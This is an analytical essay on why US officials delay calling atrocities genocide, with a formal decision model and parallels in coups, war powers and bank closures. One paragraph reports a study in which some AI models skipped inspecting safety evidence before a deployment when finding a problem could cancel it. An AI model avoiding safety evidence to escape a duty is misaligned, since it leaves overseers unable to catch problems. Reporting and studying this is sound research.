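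The policy Powell described was already in place. The United States had spent $211 million on the crisis by 2 September. It had also helped set up an African Union mission of 125 ceasefire monitors and 305 soldiers, in a region about four fifths the size of Texas. Powell announced $20.5 million to help enlarge the mission. There was no prospect of sending American troops. The Washington Times (2004) quoted Powell as saying that there "isn't much more we could do" through sanctions.

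Powell did make one new request, for a UN investigation into the crimes in Darfur. He called this an "obligation" under Article VIII of the Genocide Convention, although the step was optional, and he denied that the finding required anything else.

Before Deputy Secretary Richard Armitage let the survey team leave, he asked Powell's lawyers for a memo on what a finding of genocide would mean. They replied in June that it would have no immediate legal consequences for the United States, though it might have moral, political or policy ones. Christopher's advisers had told him much the same ten years earlier. Powell was willing to use the word because he had less to fear politically, not because the legal advice had changed. His government was already involved in Darfur, and he could tell the public in advance that its policy would not change.

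### The following year

On 18 September the Security Council set up the commission of inquiry that Powell had wanted. It also threatened to consider sanctions on Sudan's oil industry, but set no firm date. China, which had oil interests in Sudan, nearly vetoed even this, but abstained along with Algeria, Pakistan and Russia. Bush repeated the charge of genocide at the United Nations three days later.

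The commission reported in January 2005 that Sudan's government had not pursued a policy of genocide. Its members accepted that terrible crimes had taken place but did not find genocidal intent, at least among the central authorities. They added that crimes against humanity could be just as serious. Many governments had already doubted the American finding, partly because American claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction had proved false. Powell had also told the Senate very little about how he had inferred intent, the point on which the commission disagreed with him. Bosco (2005) concluded in the *Washington Post* article *Crime of Crimes* that genocide was "an unreliable trigger" for intervention.

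In late March the Security Council authorised travel bans and asset freezes on people obstructing peace in Darfur. Two days later it referred the situation to the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In April the African Union decided to enlarge its mission to more than 7,700 soldiers and police, still far too few to protect civilians across the region.

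The attacks continued after Powell's testimony. In a US diplomatic cable, apparently from April 2005 and reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, American officials reported that refugees newly arrived in Chad were describing more violence and severe food shortages. Many men had stayed in Sudan to look for rebel groups to join instead of travelling with their families. Estimates of deaths between February 2003 and August 2005 reached 400,000, according to *Death Estimates Demonstrate Severity of Crisis*, a review by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. These estimates covered different periods and populations, so they cannot show how many people died after the testimony.

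### What the finding changed

The referral to the International Criminal Court is the best evidence that the finding had some effect. The Bush administration opposed the court and could have vetoed the referral, but it abstained. Buchwald and Keith think that Powell's statement contributed to the abstention. That seems likely, because a government that had accused Sudan of genocide would have struggled to explain why it was protecting the suspects from prosecution. Spending on aid is weaker evidence, since the United States was already paying for much of the relief effort.

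The word also helped campaigners. Alex de Waal, a specialist on Sudan, wrote in the *Harvard Human Rights Journal* that the belief that genocide was taking place was instrumental in creating an exceptional citizens' movement. Campaigners had founded the Save Darfur Coalition in July 2004, two months before Powell's statement, so the statement cannot have started the movement, but it may have helped it grow. Another scholar, whom Buchwald and Keith cite, called the statement the movement's catalyst and linked it to greater press coverage and to Congress's willingness to pay for peacekeeping.

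Some critics thought the Darfur genocide finding did harm. Seymour, a political scientist, argues that American rhetoric about the conflict complicated US diplomacy and made a political settlement less likely. This could happen if rebels expected outside help and so had less reason to compromise. Human Rights Watch's *The United States and Darfur* notes that the United States was the only Security Council member to call the abuses genocide, and describes its leadership as "a mixed blessing".

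Powell had said that genocide "may still be occurring", and for years afterwards journalists and members of Congress asked whether it still was. When officials hesitated, the outcry made them reaffirm the charge, so it became harder to drop even as the conflict changed. In January 2008 Bush told reporters that "once you label it 'genocide' you obviously have to do something about it". Clinton's officials had feared that expectation, and Powell had tried to rule it out.

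### Comparing Rwanda and Darfur

Neither Clinton's government, which avoided the word, nor Bush's, which used it freely, sent troops to stop the killing. Heinze (2007), in *The Rhetoric of Genocide in U.S. Foreign Policy*, explains the difference in language mainly by what each government believed the Genocide Convention required. Clinton's officials thought it would oblige them to intervene, while Powell understood that supporting action through the United Nations would be enough.

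Heinze also points to political differences. Evangelical Christians and African-American leaders had campaigned for years about Sudan's war against the mostly non-Muslim south, and they also took up Darfur. They gave Bush a reason, which Clinton had lacked, to use the word. According to Heinze, Bush's former envoy to Sudan, John Danforth, said that the administration had never meant to intervene and had used the word to win over evangelicals. Bush could also say that the African Union should take the lead and that the US army was busy in Iraq and Afghanistan.

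At the same time, the US government had reasons not to press Sudan too hard. Sudan was supplying intelligence on terrorism and suggested that the genocide accusation might endanger a nearly finished peace agreement with the south. According to Heinze, the United States had turned its attention back to that agreement by November 2004.

With only two cases and so many differences between them, nobody can tell how much each difference mattered. Heinze's explanation from belief also doesn't fully explain why Christopher still held back from using the word after his advisers had told him that it created no legal duty. The political differences explain this better. By using the word, Bush could please supporters and point to an existing policy, whereas Clinton would have drawn attention to his policy of staying out.

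In *Rwanda and Darfur*, Straus (2006) tests two lessons that campaigners drew from 1994, that governments must name genocide and that citizens must press them to act. In Darfur's case, both conditions were met in 2004, but no effective policy to stop the killing followed. Straus thinks that focusing on the word may even be counterproductive, and that campaigners were too weak outside North America to influence other governments.

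Three years later, Straus accepted in African Arguments that genocide had probably taken place in Darfur in 2003 and 2004, but he called the argument over terminology a dead end. He argued that the word adds little leverage, since the International Criminal Court can also prosecute other atrocities, and that disagreement over the definition gives governments something to argue about. The commission's report supports the second point. But he probably understates the leverage, because the Bush administration might well have vetoed the referral to the court if it had accused Sudan of lesser crimes.

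### Other American determinations

Bellinger, a former State Department legal adviser, notes that there is no formal procedure for deciding that genocide has taken place. In 1995 the Clinton administration concluded that Iraq had committed genocide against its Kurdish population in the 1980s. It wanted a group of smaller countries to sue Iraq at the International Court of Justice, and gave its own finding little publicity so that the case would not look like an American project. No group came forward. Senior officials also spoke of genocide in Burundi in the mid-1990s, though Buchwald and Keith could not confirm that the department had made a formal finding.

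The United States used force in Kosovo without a determination of genocide. When NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 to stop attacks on Kosovo's Albanians, American officials usually spoke of "indicators of genocide", though senior ones referred to genocide more directly a few times. They said the case for the bombing did not depend on whether genocide had occurred. David Scheffer, then the ambassador for war crimes issues, recalled that the phrase "indicators of genocide" ended reporters' questions about the word. The phrase was as cautious as "acts of genocide" had been in 1994, but nobody could accuse a government that was already bombing Serbia of using it to avoid acting.

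The table covers the main determinations since Darfur. The Rapid Support Forces, or RSF, grew out of the Janjaweed and have been fighting Sudan's army since April 2023.

| Determination | Time since first serious evidence | Measures already in place | Measures that followed | The violence since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, March 2016 | 19 months from the attack on the Yazidis | Air strikes since August 2014 | The military campaign continued; a 2018 law authorised aid for victims | The group lost its last territory in March 2019 but continued to carry out attacks |
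| China, over the Uyghurs, January 2021 | About three years from reports of mass detention; seven months from evidence of forced birth control | Sanctions on officials; a ban on cotton from Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region | More sanctions, with allies; a near-total import ban on goods from Xinjiang, in force from June 2022 | China closed some camps but kept many people in prison |
| Myanmar, over the Rohingya, March 2022 | Four years and seven months from the army's campaign of August 2017 | Sanctions on commanders | About $1 million for UN investigators; more sanctions on the army | New attacks drove about 150,000 more people into Bangladesh between early 2024 and mid-2025 |
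| RSF in Sudan, January 2025 | About 20 months from the first killings of Massalit civilians in West Darfur | Sanctions on RSF companies and a deputy leader | Sanctions on its leader and seven companies | The RSF captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025 and killed thousands of civilians |

Most of the measures that followed these findings added to existing sanctions. The import ban of 2022 went furthest, because customs officers now assume that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. But Congress had been working on that law since 2020, so the determination can only have been part of the reason for it.

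The United States used military force only against Islamic State. President Obama ordered air strikes in August 2014, when the group's fighters surrounded tens of thousands of Yazidis, a religious minority, on Mount Sinjar in Iraq. He said he wanted to prevent "a potential act of genocide". Secretary of State John Kerry announced the genocide determination 19 months later. Officials had spent much of that time arguing about whether it should also cover Christians, to whom Islamic State claimed to offer the choice of paying a tax. Kerry included them, along with Shia Muslims.

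None of the findings did much to restrain the people accused. Islamic State lost its territory because several armies defeated it. Rohingya were still fleeing to Bangladesh three years after the finding about Myanmar. The RSF carried out the mass killings in El Fasher, in the region Powell had spoken about in 2004, nine months after the United States accused it of genocide.

The timing suggests that governments prefer to use the word when they risk little by doing so. Mike Pompeo accused China of genocide on 19 January 2021, his last full day as Secretary of State, and left the next administration to deal with the consequences. His successor, Antony Blinken, announced the finding about the RSF thirteen days before leaving office.

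The Rohingya case shows more clearly how the diplomatic risk of using the word can change. In March 2016 the State Department sent Congress a report on attacks against the Rohingya that did not discuss whether the attacks amounted to genocide. The department was hoping for reforms from Myanmar's new civilian government, and two months later it eased sanctions. Blinken made the genocide determination in 2022, a year after the generals had overthrown that government, when the United States had much less of a relationship with Myanmar to protect.

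By mid-2022 President Biden had named more genocides than any of his predecessors, according to *Calling Genocide by its Name*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI. He had recognised the Ottoman Empire's killing of Armenians during the First World War as genocide and had described Russia's war in Ukraine the same way. In the Armenian case there was nothing left to prevent, and he was already arming Ukraine when he used the word. *US sees genocides against Uyghurs and Armenians but consistency elusive*, a 2021 news report, quotes experts who doubted that the United States had become more consistent.

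Some campaigners have drawn the same conclusion. Buchwald and Keith found that disappointment over Darfur and the slow decision on Islamic State made them less willing to ask for genocide determinations. From 2013, State Department staff discussed a legal analysis of the massacres in South Sudan and the Central African Republic, but do not seem to have pursued it. They doubted they could find enough evidence and thought their time might be better spent on other parts of the response.

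### Whether the word moves public opinion

In 1994, Susan Rice reportedly asked how voters would react if the government used the word and then did nothing. Later polling suggests that her worry was reasonable. Verasight's *Nearly eight-in-ten Americans say the U.S. should act against genocide* (2025) reports that 79 per cent of American adults surveyed in September 2025 said the United States has an obligation to act against an ongoing genocide. Of all adults surveyed, 28 per cent favoured intervention by all necessary means, 26 per cent wanted limited intervention and 25 per cent wanted only non-military steps. But people find it easy to support a principle when they haven't been told which country is involved or what intervening would require.

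An experiment described in OpenGlobalRights' *Naming crimes* tested the word's effect more directly. Researchers gave a representative sample of 300 Americans an invented news story about ethnic fighting in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In the story, government forces had killed 20,000 civilians in three months, and the Red Cross warned that hundreds of thousands more might die. Half the versions quoted a State Department spokesman and the UN secretary-general calling this genocide, and the rest quoted them condemning the killing of civilians without using the word. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so any difference between the groups' answers should come from the word or from chance.

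Readers who saw the word "genocide" were more certain that it applied. Forty-one per cent of them said that the violence should "definitely" be called genocide, compared with 26 per cent of those who did not see the word. But they were hardly more likely to support intervention, to see the killers as evil or to see the victims as innocent. The differences on these questions were at most 0.3 points on a six-point scale, and none was statistically significant.

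This is good evidence against a large effect on individual readers, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. If each group had 150 people and their answers had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which is plausible for such a scale, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 0.32 points. A real effect of 0.3 points would then usually be indistinguishable from chance. Detecting it four times out of five would have required about 340 people in each group.

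Among readers who did not see the word "genocide", 77 per cent still said that the violence should "probably" or "definitely" be called that, compared with 80 per cent of those who did see it. The experiment therefore shows that an official label adds little once people know that a government has killed 20,000 civilians. But in April 1994 many Americans did not know the equivalent facts about Rwanda, or thought they were hearing about a civil war, so the word might have given them new information.

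A survey also cannot measure everything officials feared. A State Department spokesperson has to answer reporters, members of Congress and campaigners. They can quote the word back to the government for years, as they did over Darfur. A few thousand organised people may put more pressure on an official than a small change in average opinion does.

### What the later cases can show about April 1994

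The effect of using the word "genocide" is hard to measure because governments choose when to use it. A government may use it after deciding to act, as in the case of Islamic State, and the word will then seem to have led to action that would have happened anyway. It may also use the word because nobody expects much to follow, which makes the word seem to have little effect. The later cases include both kinds, so counting how often action followed a determination of genocide would not show the word's effect.

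Researchers would ideally compare similar crises in which a government's choice of word was unrelated to its willingness to act, but no such set of cases exists. The next best evidence is a government doing something it had previously opposed after determining that genocide had occurred. The clearest example is the American abstention that allowed the Security Council to refer Darfur to the International Criminal Court. The referral came 203 days after Powell testified that genocide had been committed in Darfur, about twice the length of the genocide in Rwanda.

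In one way, the word might have achieved more in 1994 than in 2004. China and Russia protected Sudan at the Security Council, so even a determined American government would have struggled to get strong measures through. Over Rwanda, the United States was one of the main obstacles. It had pressed for the peacekeepers' withdrawal, and it could have reversed its position without persuading a hostile great power. Powell had also not yet shown, through his disclaimer, that a government could call something genocide and continue as before.

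But fewer people would have pressed for action after the word was used about Rwanda than did over Sudan. Churches and civil rights groups had spent years campaigning about Sudan, and Rwanda had no equivalent. A movement that took months to grow would have come too late for most of the victims.

Buchwald and Keith think that pressure to acknowledge genocide helped move the United States from cutting UNAMIR to reinforcing it. The Security Council voted for the larger force on 17 May 1994, four days before Christopher authorised even the phrase "acts of genocide", so the demand for the word may have had an effect before the government used it. If Christopher had spoken of genocide in late April, the vote might have come earlier, but the United Nations would still have had to find soldiers and transport them to Rwanda.

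Using the word was most likely to make a difference before the 21 April vote to cut the UN force to 270, because keeping soldiers already in Kigali required no new troops. To affect that vote, officials would have had to use the word within two weeks of the plane crash. Joyce Leader had reported systematic killing by then, but CIA analysts first wrote of "the genocide" on 23 April, two days after the vote.

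## How a duty attached to a label changes the decision to use it

In a small model of one official's decision, a duty to act can delay the use of a label by two weeks or more, even when the official reads the evidence honestly. The model's numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what anyone in Washington thought.

### One official's decision

Suppose an official has to decide whether to give a crisis its official name and thinks that the crisis is real with probability p. Three costs matter, and all of them fall on the official, not on the victims:

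- L is the blame if the crisis is real and the official has not named it.
- F is the cost of a false alarm.
- D is the cost of the duty that comes with the name.

Silence costs L if the crisis is real, so its expected cost is pL. Using the name costs D in every case, plus F if the crisis is not real, which makes D + (1 − p)F. The official does better by using the name when pL is at least as large as that sum, or in other words when

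p ≥ (F + D) / (L + F).

Let L be 100 and F be 20, so missing a real crisis is five times as bad as a false alarm. To turn probabilities into dates, suppose the official starts at p = 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19, and new reports double the odds every week.

| Cost of the duty (D) | Probability the official needs | Weeks until the official uses the name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 4.2 |
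| 80 | 0.83 | 6.6 |
| 100 or more | No uncertain case qualifies | Never |

An official facing a duty with a burden of 40 reads the same reports as one who faces no duty, but uses the name more than two weeks later. Raising the burden to 80 adds the same delay again. The last 20 units, from 80 up to L, add far more delay, because the odds the official needs before using the name are (F + D) to (L − D), which grow without limit as D approaches L.

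The same rule, without the duty, applies to doctors deciding whether to treat a patient. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard version, in which a doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes 1/(1 + B/H). B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one, so if B is nine times H, the doctor should treat once the probability passes 10 per cent. The study gave invented cases to 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, and fewer chose to treat as the benefit shrank relative to the harm. The evidence is modest because the sample was small and the instructions told participants that treatment was right above a certain probability. A model that included intuition and regret also predicted the answers better than one based only on expected benefits and harms. Officials, like doctors,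 probably don't calculate a threshold, but their decisions may still move in the direction the formula implies.

The better evidence comes from criminal trials, where the label is "guilty" and the sentence follows from it. Andreoni (1991) argued that if jurors must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, a heavier penalty makes them less likely to convict. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, tested this on trials at London's Old Bailey between 1772 and 1871. They compared changes in verdicts between offences for which England abolished the death penalty and offences for which it did not. They also compared verdicts before and after the American Revolution stopped Britain from shipping convicts to America. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018), the chance of conviction rose by 22 percentage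 points when the death penalty was abolished and by about 5 when the shipments stopped, and it stayed higher.

The punishment changed what juries decided, even though it was not one of the facts they had to decide. Those jurors did not have to carry out the sentence or pay for it, so any reluctance to convict was mostly a matter of conscience. An official whose own department must find the troops or the money has an additional reason to hesitate before using the label.

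### Duties that exist only in belief

D is the burden the official expects the duty to impose, so a duty the official merely believes in has the same effect as a real one. An official who sees a 50% chance of a duty with a burden of 80 will act roughly as if D were 40.

Doctors who fear lawsuits are a good parallel to officials who avoid the word "genocide", because both respond to what they believe the law will do to them. *Defensive Medicine* (Katz, 2019) reports that American physicians overestimate their own legal risk, and that their sense of it rarely matches how strict their state's law is. *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?* describes an experiment in which physicians watched patients who had the same symptoms and concerns but differed in how critically they spoke. Critical patients led physicians to choose about 11 percentage points more intensive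 treatment than expert panels consider acceptable. The effect faded once the researchers allowed for how much legal risk each physician perceived, and physicians who perceived a relatively high risk performed over 17 points more defensive acts. The researchers varied the patients' manner and not the law, so the link with perceived risk is only a correlation. The parallel is also inexact because fear of the law makes doctors do more, whereas it makes officials say less.

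Legal advice can therefore reduce only the part of D that comes from legal worry. If an official expects 30 units of legal trouble and 50 of political trouble, a reassuring memo from the lawyers lowers D from 80 to 50 and the required probability from 0.83 to 0.58. On this reading, most of Christopher's D was political, because he remained cautious even after his advisers reassured him about the law.

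### When a weaker phrase is available

Officials can often use a milder phrase instead of using the name or staying silent. Suppose that the phrase carries no duty, reduces an official's blame in a real crisis from 100 units to 30, and brings 10 units of blame instead of 20 in a false alarm. If p is the probability that the crisis is real, the expected blame from using the phrase is 30p + 10(1 − p).

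The official prefers this phrase to silence once p reaches 0.125, before anyone would use the real name even if it carried no duty. With no duty, the official switches to the real name at p = 0.25. With D = 20, the official waits until p = 0.75, and with D at 30 or more, never uses the real name while any doubt remains. The milder phrase leaves only 30 units of blame even if the crisis is certain, so the official would not accept a duty with a higher D to avoid that blame. Without the phrase, D would have to reach 100 to keep the official from ever using the real name.

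"Acts of genocide" fits this description, but only until reporters began to question the phrase, after which it no longer spared anyone much blame.

A milder label need not be an evasion if it carries a duty of its own. Teichman (2018) describes a scheme in criminal law where courts convict defendants of specially designed lesser offences when the proof falls somewhat short, and reduce the punishment to match. A similar set of official labels would attach a small duty to the milder one, so an official who was half sure would have to do something. The phrase officials used in 1994 carried no duty, so they could keep using it indefinitely with little consequence for themselves.

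### When knowledge triggers the duty

A duty that depends on knowledge, such as the duty to prevent genocide, still applies when officials choose another word. But an official may try to escape the duty by not finding out what is happening.

Suppose an official could find out whether the crisis is real without effort or expense, and let p be the probability that it is. If it is real, an official who inquires must accept a duty with a burden of 40, so the expected burden of inquiring is 40p. An official who does not inquire can later say that nobody knew. Suppose this excuse cuts the blame, measured on the same scale, from 100 to 30, so the expected blame for not inquiring is 30p. Both amounts grow in proportion to p, so the official is better off not inquiring however likely the crisis is, and more alarming rumours will not prompt an inquiry.

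In experiments, many people avoid learning how their choices affect others. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants who could easily find this out. Forty per cent chose not to look. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when researchers gave people the information. Vu and colleagues find evidence that people want an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves, so ignorance can be attractive even when nobody else will assign blame. These findings about individuals may not apply to a government, which has analysts whose job is to find out.

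An experiment on AI models separated the effect of a duty from the effect of its consequences. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) measured how often four models inspected safety evidence before going ahead with a deployment. When inspection carried no penalty or obligation, all four always looked. The experiment then added a duty to fix any problem, which could delay or cancel the deployment. Inspection fell to 40 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and 90 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, while two newer models still looked every time. When the duty remained but the threat of cancellation was removed, o3 recovered to 86 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 to 96, so most of the avoidance came from that threat. AI models are not officials, but the result is a reason not to assume that every duty deters.

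Companies face the same choice when they test products. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a firm that can pay to learn how harmful its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good results and hides bad ones. Buyers cannot tell whether a silent firm is hiding bad results or never tested, so silence only partly damages sales. If disclosure is compulsory, a firm that tests must publish bad results too. Testing is then worth less to firms, so fewer of them test. Polinsky and Shavell warn that a duty which discourages enough testing would be "self-defeating", since there would be little to disclose. Either rule can be better for the public, depending on how much testing the duty discourages and how much buyers gain from seeing bad results.

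They also note that compulsory disclosure would be clearly better if a government could perfectly control how much testing firms did. The two rules become equivalent if firms must compensate for all harm, whether or not they were careful. Officials would be in a roughly similar position if they were blamed for the outcome regardless of what they knew. If ignorance no longer reduces the blame from 100 to 30, the inquiry is worth making whenever the burden of the duty is less than 100.

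Courts have moved in that direction with wilful blindness, the doctrine that deliberately avoiding knowledge can count as having it. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) distinguishes it from negligence. A firm must be aware that something is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. In one example, a regulator tells a bank that certain transactions probably evade sanctions, and the bank's choice not to run a test that would identify them becomes evidence against it. The doctrine would apply to a minister who cancelled an inquiry, but it would be much harder to apply to one who never thought of ordering it.

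### Delay by regulators

An official may also hope that the problem won't have to be dealt with until after they leave office. If there is an even chance of that, L counts for only 50. With D at 40, the probability the official needs before using the label then rises from 0.50 to 0.86. When the duty will fall on a successor, as with Pompeo's finding on China, the required probability falls because the official's own D is close to zero.

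Economists have studied this kind of delay in bank regulation, where they call it forbearance. Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw (2015), in *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks*, used regulators' past decisions to estimate how costly they considered closing a troubled bank, beyond the direct cost to the deposit insurance fund. This is close to an estimate of D. They found that regulators delayed because they wanted to put off costs, disliked closing the largest and smallest troubled banks, and came under political influence. Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated that delay itself cost up to $18.5 billion in the closure of 433 American banks.

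Giving the decision to someone with no selfish motive does not always solve the problem. *Rules versus Discretion in Bank Resolution* (White and Walther, 2019) models a regulator who wants only what is best for society and knows more than the public about a weak bank. The regulator can order a bail-in, which cuts the bank's debt to its long-term creditors so that they, rather than taxpayers, bear the losses. But if short-term lenders take a tough bail-in as a sign of hidden trouble, they may refuse to renew their loans, and the bank will collapse.

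After bad public news, the best plan is to fix the bail-in in advance, whatever the regulator privately knows, because lenders then learn nothing from it. A regulator with discretion will not keep to this plan. If its private news is good, it will choose a milder bail-in to reassure lenders, who will then take a tough bail-in as a sign of bad private news. White and Walther therefore recommend binding rules after bad public news and discretion after good public news.

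A government that uses an emergency label also reveals what it knows and how seriously it takes the situation. A rule based on public facts would remove that signal and the official's chance to weigh D. It would also be cruder because it would ignore secret intelligence.

### Why a duty may still be worth having

Attaching a duty to a label can still lead to more action, even if officials then use the label less often. Suppose that without a duty, officials use the label in 90 per cent of real crises and governments act in 10 per cent of those, so action follows in 9 per cent of real crises. Suppose that with a duty, officials use the label in only 40 per cent of real crises, but governments act in 60 per cent of those. Action then follows in 24 per cent of real crises, more than two and a half times as many.

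If governments use the label in 40 per cent of crises, the duty is an improvement when they act in more than 22.5 per cent of those cases. That threshold is low for a duty that someone can enforce, but a duty that officials fear and then ignore could easily miss it. Powell's disclaimer over Darfur instead separated the word from any duty to act, which made it easy to use but took away much of its force.

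The duty also makes the label more believable. An official who faces no duty uses the label once p reaches 0.17, and if that estimate is accurate, five out of six borderline cases will be false alarms. When D is 80, only one in six will be.

However, a heavier duty does not always lead to more action. If the duty is so heavy that officials use the label in only one real crisis in ten, action can follow in at most 10 per cent of crises, even if governments act every time the label is used. Andreoni similarly concluded that imposing the maximum penalty for every offence may encourage crime because juries will convict less often, so penalties should rise with the seriousness of the offence.

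### What the model leaves out

The model treats D as fixed, but it can depend on how other people react to the label. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses an AI company that has evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. A warning helps others to protect themselves, but a rival may also infer from it that the company is ahead and speed up its own research. The companies with the most valuable leads lose most from this, so they withhold warnings more often. Rewarding companies for reporting produces more warnings, but under some conditions it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Other people's reactions to the label could likewise partly undo a reformer's attempt to reduce D.

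Some officials want the duty, such as those trying to persuade Congress to pay for a rescue. For them, D is negative, and at D = −10 the required probability falls to 0.08. These officials will raise more false alarms, and colleagues who know this may discount their warnings.

Governments also rarely leave the decision to one person. Suppose three agencies have the same L and F but face duties with burdens of 0, 40 and 80 units. If any of them may use the name, it comes after 1.9 weeks, but if all three must agree, it takes 6.6 weeks. Sharing the blame can prevent the name from being used at all. If three agencies split the 100 units of blame equally, each loses 33 by staying silent, so none will ever use the name if the duty's burden on each is 40.

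The most serious omission is sincere disagreement. An official who started at p = 0.01 and faced no duty would use the word after 4.3 weeks, almost the same time as one who started at 0.05 and faced a duty with a burden of 40 (4.2 weeks). An outside observer could not tell the sceptic from the official avoiding a duty without a record of what each believed at the time.

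## Other official labels that carry duties: coups, hostilities, health emergencies and failing banks

Governments call killings genocide so rarely that it is hard to tell how an attached duty affects their use of the word. Officials have to decide more often whether to use some other labels that carry duties. In US law, a military coup cuts off aid, hostilities start a deadline for withdrawing troops, and a bank that has run out of capital must close. The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international health emergency, which affected countries fear will reduce their trade.

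### Military coups

Since the 1980s, Congress has included a ban on aid after a coup, now section 7008, in its annual foreign aid laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025), the ban applies when the military deposes a "duly elected" head of government or plays a decisive role in the overthrow. In practice it mostly stops military aid, because humanitarian aid, much health aid and support for elections are exempt. It stays in force until the secretary of state certifies to Congress that the country again has an elected government.

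The State Department decides whether the ban applies. It has no deadline, and the section does not require it to decide at all.

On 3 July 2013 Egypt's army removed Mohamed Morsi, who had won a presidential election a year earlier, and suspended the constitution. Egypt was receiving $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. On 26 July a State Department spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, told reporters that the law did not require a formal determination of whether a coup had taken place, and that making one was not in the national interest. That October the administration held back some aircraft, other weapons and $260 million in cash, which it could do without calling the takeover a coup. It released the weapons in 2015. Congress did not insist on a determination either, and from the 2014 budget onwards it allowed aid to Egypt, with conditions, even if other laws would have barred it.

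Ten months later, on 22 May 2014, the Thai army seized power. John Kerry, still secretary of state, called it a military coup the same day, and the State Department soon suspended about $3.5 million in military aid. The legal case for calling it a coup was weaker than in Egypt, but far less American aid was at stake. A Thai court had already removed the elected prime minister two weeks earlier, so the army overthrew only a caretaker.

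The finding on Myanmar was just as quick. The army detained the country's elected leaders on 1 February 2021, and the State Department announced the next day that this was a military coup. The facts were unusually clear, and very little American aid went to Myanmar's government, so the finding required few cuts.

The decision was harder in Niger, where soldiers detained President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. The United States had about 1,000 troops in the country and a drone base that had cost some $110 million. The State Department paused some aid in early August but did not formally label the takeover a coup until 10 October, 76 days after it began. In August a Pentagon spokeswoman said that a formal designation would change what the United States could do in the region and how it could work with Niger's army. The delay was not only about aid, because diplomats also hoped to restore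 Bazoum, and declaring the coup complete might have undermined them. The designation suspended about $200 million in aid. Niger's military government ordered the American troops out in March 2024.

By then the secretary of state could exempt individual programmes from the ban by certifying that this was in the interest of national security. Congress had added this waiver in the 2023 budget. Its stated aim was to "improve consistency and transparency". If officials know they can save the programmes they care about most, they should be less reluctant to apply the label. They applied it to Niger and to Gabon, where the army took power on 30 August 2023 and the finding came 54 days later. Neither finding was quick, and the department did not use the waiver until 2024, when it exempted maritime security aid to Gabon. Two cases are too few to show whether the waiver made the findings easier.

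Officials have also cut the aid while avoiding the label. When soldiers arrested the president of Honduras in 2009 and flew him out of the country, the State Department called it a "coup d'état" but not a "military coup", citing the support of the legislature and the courts. The distinction resembles the use of "acts of genocide" for Rwanda. After a coup in Niger in 2010, officials suggested that the president had stopped being duly elected when he extended his own rule. In both cases they suspended aid as section 7008 would have required, but the Congressional Research Service points out that they could restart programmes when they chose because they had not applied the label.

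### Hostilities

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 over President Nixon's veto. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), it requires a president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war to tell Congress within 48 hours. The president must then withdraw the forces within 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation or extends the period, but can take 30 more days if the troops' safety during the withdrawal requires it.

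The 60 days run from the date the report was due, so a president should not be able to avoid the deadline by never sending one. But the resolution does not define "hostilities". A House committee wrote in 1973 that the word covered confrontations in which no shots had yet been fired but there was a clear danger of armed conflict. Presidents' lawyers have read it much more narrowly, and courts have dismissed the lawsuits brought to enforce the deadline.

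#### Libya and the boat strikes

President Obama joined the bombing of Libya on 19 March 2011 and reported it to Congress two days later. The 60 days ended on 20 May, but the operation continued until the end of October. In June, the State Department's legal adviser told a Senate committee that the president was complying with the resolution (Koh, 2011, *Libya and War Powers*). He argued that the operation fell short of hostilities because the mission was limited, American forces were exposed to little danger, the conflict was unlikely to escalate, and the military means were modest.

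The administration accepted that its forces were in an "armed conflict" but not in "hostilities", a distinction the Federation of American Scientists pointed out. JURIST's *US Involvement and the War Powers Resolution* cites a *New York Times* report that the Pentagon's general counsel and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had told Obama that the fighting did count as hostilities. That office normally settles such questions within the government, so Obama's choice of the more convenient opinion is fairly strong evidence that he was avoiding the label.

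In 2025 the Trump administration took the argument about danger further. On 4 September it told Congress that it had attacked an alleged drug-smuggling boat in the Caribbean two days earlier. More attacks followed, killing dozens of people. The Daily Herald reported that T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told lawmakers shortly before the 60 days ended on 3 November that the strikes were not hostilities and that the administration would seek neither an extension nor approval. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* cites an official who said that most of the strikes came from drones, launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans.

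On this reading, the more one-sided an attack is, the less likely it is to count as hostilities. Yet in October the administration had told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, a status it needed to justify killing their members. As they had over Libya, officials claimed the legal powers that came with one term while rejecting another that would have set a deadline.

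#### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. President Trump reported this on 2 March, so the 60 days ended on 1 May. Trump did not deny that the attacks were hostilities, which would have been very hard given the scale of the bombing. On 1 May, he wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities "have terminated", because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire began on 7 April (quoted in CBS News, *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"*, 2026).

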